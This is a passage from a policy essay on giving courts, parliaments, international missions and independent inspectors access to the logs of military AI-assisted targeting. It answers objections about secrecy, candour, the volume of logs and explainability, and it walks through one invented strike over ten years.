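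Courts don't need general access to strike records. A judge should order the disclosure of only the parts relevant to a claim or charge, and decide how much of them the parties may see. An inquest into one death doesn't need the records of other strikes that month, but a case about a faulty program might.

International missions should see fewer records than national bodies, and see them later, mainly because few states would accept anything else. They need the hashes from the start, or a state could rewrite its records undetected while it negotiates. The delay Altmann suggested seems reasonable for the contents of the records, but it is too long when atrocities are still going on. A mission would then have to rely on survivors, satellite images and whatever the state's own inspector publishes.

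Any of these overseers can be denied a record because it contains an ally's material. States that share targeting software should therefore agree in advance to let each other's inspectors read shared entries, and name an official who must answer requests within a set time.

Several proposals from 2026 overlap with this scheme. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) proposes that the European Union make tamper-proof targeting logs a condition of lawful use. Member states would report targeting errors caused wholly or partly by AI to a shared database, open to parliamentary bodies and, after redaction, to academic researchers. A committee of the European Parliament would also arrange classified briefings with defence ministries. The database is a good idea and would greatly speed up the kind of comparison that Azmat Khan made. But a state would first have to accept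 that AI had contributed to an error, which is disputed in the case of Minab. The briefings would also be voluntary. It would be safer for states to report every strike that harmed civilians and record what software staff used.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states ensure human control, traceability and other safeguards. The group also wants common practices for auditing and post-attack reviews, and accessible ways for victims to seek redress. Its recommendations don't assign access to particular overseers, and a victim seeking redress would still need some access to the strike's records.

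### The case for leaving the records with the military

Military investigators already have the clearances, know the weapons and can start within hours. Israel's fact-finding team reported on the World Central Kitchen strike in 72 hours. Soldiers may also speak more freely to people who understand combat. If the investigators do their job well, each outsider who reads the records adds a risk of disclosure and may contribute little else.

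Existing law can also make outside scrutiny seem unnecessary. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West 2024) argues that the current rules on the responsibility of commanders and states are sufficient to maintain accountability when armed forces use AI. West sees the main task as ensuring that commanders have predictability, training and discipline before they take legal responsibility for a system.

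West is probably right that AI leaves no general gap in the law, since a commander who approves a strike remains responsible for it. But someone has to read the log to establish what the commander knew, and in the released American files the reader often belonged to the command that had approved the strike. Those files are the best available evidence of how militaries examine themselves across many cases, and they include mix-ups between villages and almost no interviews. They cover one country's air war, so a better-run system might do better, but outsiders could find out only by examining some of its files.

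Military investigators should still go first in most cases and keep responsibility for discipline and urgent safety fixes. An inspector with a sealed copy of the records doesn't interfere with that work, so the two should work in parallel. The inspector should read what the investigators read and report to somebody outside the ministry if the investigators' conclusions don't match the evidence.

### Five objections

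The most serious worry is that enemies will learn how the targeting works. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) warns that too much openness could show hostile actors how to poison a system's data or interfere with it. In the warehouse example, fighters who learned that lorry traffic raises the score could send their lorries to a school. This risk is a strong reason not to publish a program's settings, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a few cleared inspectors. Most of the fields that matter for accountability, such as the time of approval and whether anyone opened a warning, reveal little to an enemy after a few months. None of the thirteen cases documents an enemy gaining from an overseer's confidential reading of the records, although a government would have good reason not to announce such a loss.

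Officers may also write less if they expect outsiders to read their records. Remarks like "this area is poppin", from the Mosul messages, could be lost, because nobody would write that for a judge, yet it is good evidence of the mood in the room. But secrecy doesn't guarantee honesty. Australian soldiers falsified reports that they expected only their own headquarters to read. No study seems to have compared the candour of strike records before and after outsiders gained access, so the size of the effect is unknown.

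A partial remedy is to rely less on staff being candid. Software can record which screens they opened and when, whatever they write. For written comments, Küsters and Conradie offer a useful model, a reporting scheme based on European aviation rules. Those rules generally protect people who report honest mistakes, but not those who were grossly negligent. Armed forces could bar the use of honest doubts in a log as evidence in disciplinary cases, and punish false entries severely.

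The number of logs is easier to deal with. Küsters and Conradie cite a goal for the Maven system of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each member of staff. Nobody could read all of those, but a random sample of 60 records would very probably expose a common defect, and this hardly changes if the force makes 100,000 decisions instead of 5,000. The sample would still miss most isolated crimes. At two hours per record, it would take one inspector about three working weeks. A full AI decision trail would take longer to read than the released American files, which averaged only about four pages each. Software can check every log for simple faults, such as an approval timed after the weapon's release.

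Critics of parliamentary access say that politicians leak secrets and use them against their opponents. Partisanship does affect who asks about a strike. No Republican signed the senators' letter of March 2026 about Minab, although both parties backed the later limit on the defence secretary's travel money. A governing majority can also protect its own ministers by refusing to ask. A fair rule would let a quarter of the committee start an inquiry but require wider agreement before anyone publishes classified details. Members could read the records in a secure room, without telephones or copies, and face prosecution for disclosure, as members of the British committee do.

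Nobody seems to have compared the number of leaks from cleared committees with the number from ministries. In the Minab case, most of the early details came from unnamed officials, and newspapers obtained or exposed important records in the Hull, Kunduz and Hawija cases. Denying overseers access does not prevent leaks, and can even encourage them if officials who think something is wrong cannot report it to anyone with clearance.

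The last objection is that outsiders can't interpret AI systems. Marijan explains that people often cannot reconstruct how a large neural network reached an output, and that the available explanations are approximations. She quotes an Israeli colonel who is sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning that he can follow the critical steps without knowing what each artificial neuron does. Traceability is also enough for many of an inspector's questions. An inspector doesn't need to understand neural networks to read that a warning was on the screen for 55 seconds and that nobody opened it. Marijan also notes that telling a malfunction from a human fault requires more explanation. For that, the inspectorate must employ engineers, who will have time to rerun the program, unlike the officer.

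*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) points out that if a supplier controls a model, even the armed force may be unable to reconstruct why it produced or refused an output. The paper proposes that the state own the logs, fix the version in use and be able to replace the model. It does not test a system, but any inspector would want the same conditions. A purchasing contract could also require the supplier to answer the inspector's questions.

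Poor access also makes outsiders more likely to make mistakes. Küsters and Conradie write that it appears "increasingly certain" that Claude, as part of Maven, identified the Minab school as a target. Their claim goes well beyond the public evidence and contradicts the former military officials who told Albergotti that human analysts were at fault. Access to the target's edit history could have corrected them. Outsiders also sometimes know things the military doesn't, as when Azmat Khan found the right village without needing expertise in AI.

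### One invented strike over ten years

To see how the scheme would apply to the warehouse, suppose the ranking program scored it 0.87 as a rocket store, nobody opened the warning about the eleven-day-old satellite image, and a colonel approved the attack. The warehouse held grain, and the explosion killed a family of five next door.

One day after the strike, the inspectorate already holds the hashes of the log entries, because the unit sealed each entry as staff made it. A local hospital reports five deaths, which starts an inquiry without anyone having to file a complaint. Inspectors copy the log, the target folder, the video and the legal advice, and order the supplier to keep version 4.2 of the program. They also check the munitions list for any bomb that has no matching log. No one in parliament has read any of these records, but the minister has a week to tell the defence committee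 that civilians may have died.

At 60 days, the inspectors have questioned the analyst and the colonel and rerun the program without the old image. The score fell to 0.71, below the 0.80 threshold for nominating a building. They then sampled 60 other strikes from the same month and found that staff had left the same warning unopened in 22 of them. This changes the inquiry, because the analyst's lapse now looks like a habit of the whole cell.

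Committee members read the approval, the warning entry and the inspectors' findings in a secure room. They ask the minister why the software let a target go forward with an unread warning. The minister refuses to show them the image, which came from an ally. A judge upholds the refusal but orders the minister to confirm the image's date, the only fact about it that the committee needs. The public gets a short statement giving the number of dead and the probable cause.

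A year after the strike, the family's relatives have sued, and the judge has read the whole log in private. The relatives' lawyers receive the warning field, which they check against the hash, and a summary of the remaining intelligence. A security-cleared advocate argues for the relatives in the closed hearing. Prosecutors decide not to charge the colonel, because the warning appeared only on the analyst's screen. An international mission, whose treaty the state has joined, asks whether a person approved the attack before the weapon's release and whether the program had shown a warning. It verifies each answer from a single field of the log, without learning the colonel's name.

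After ten years, the archive publishes the file and shows where the strike falls in the full series, so that researchers can compare it with hundreds of others. Officials may still redact a passage, but they have to justify the redaction to a judge, and the file's age is no longer a sufficient reason to withhold or release it. Version 4.2 will probably be obsolete by then, so its settings can be published. The name of the man who counted the lorries stays redacted because he may still live in the town.
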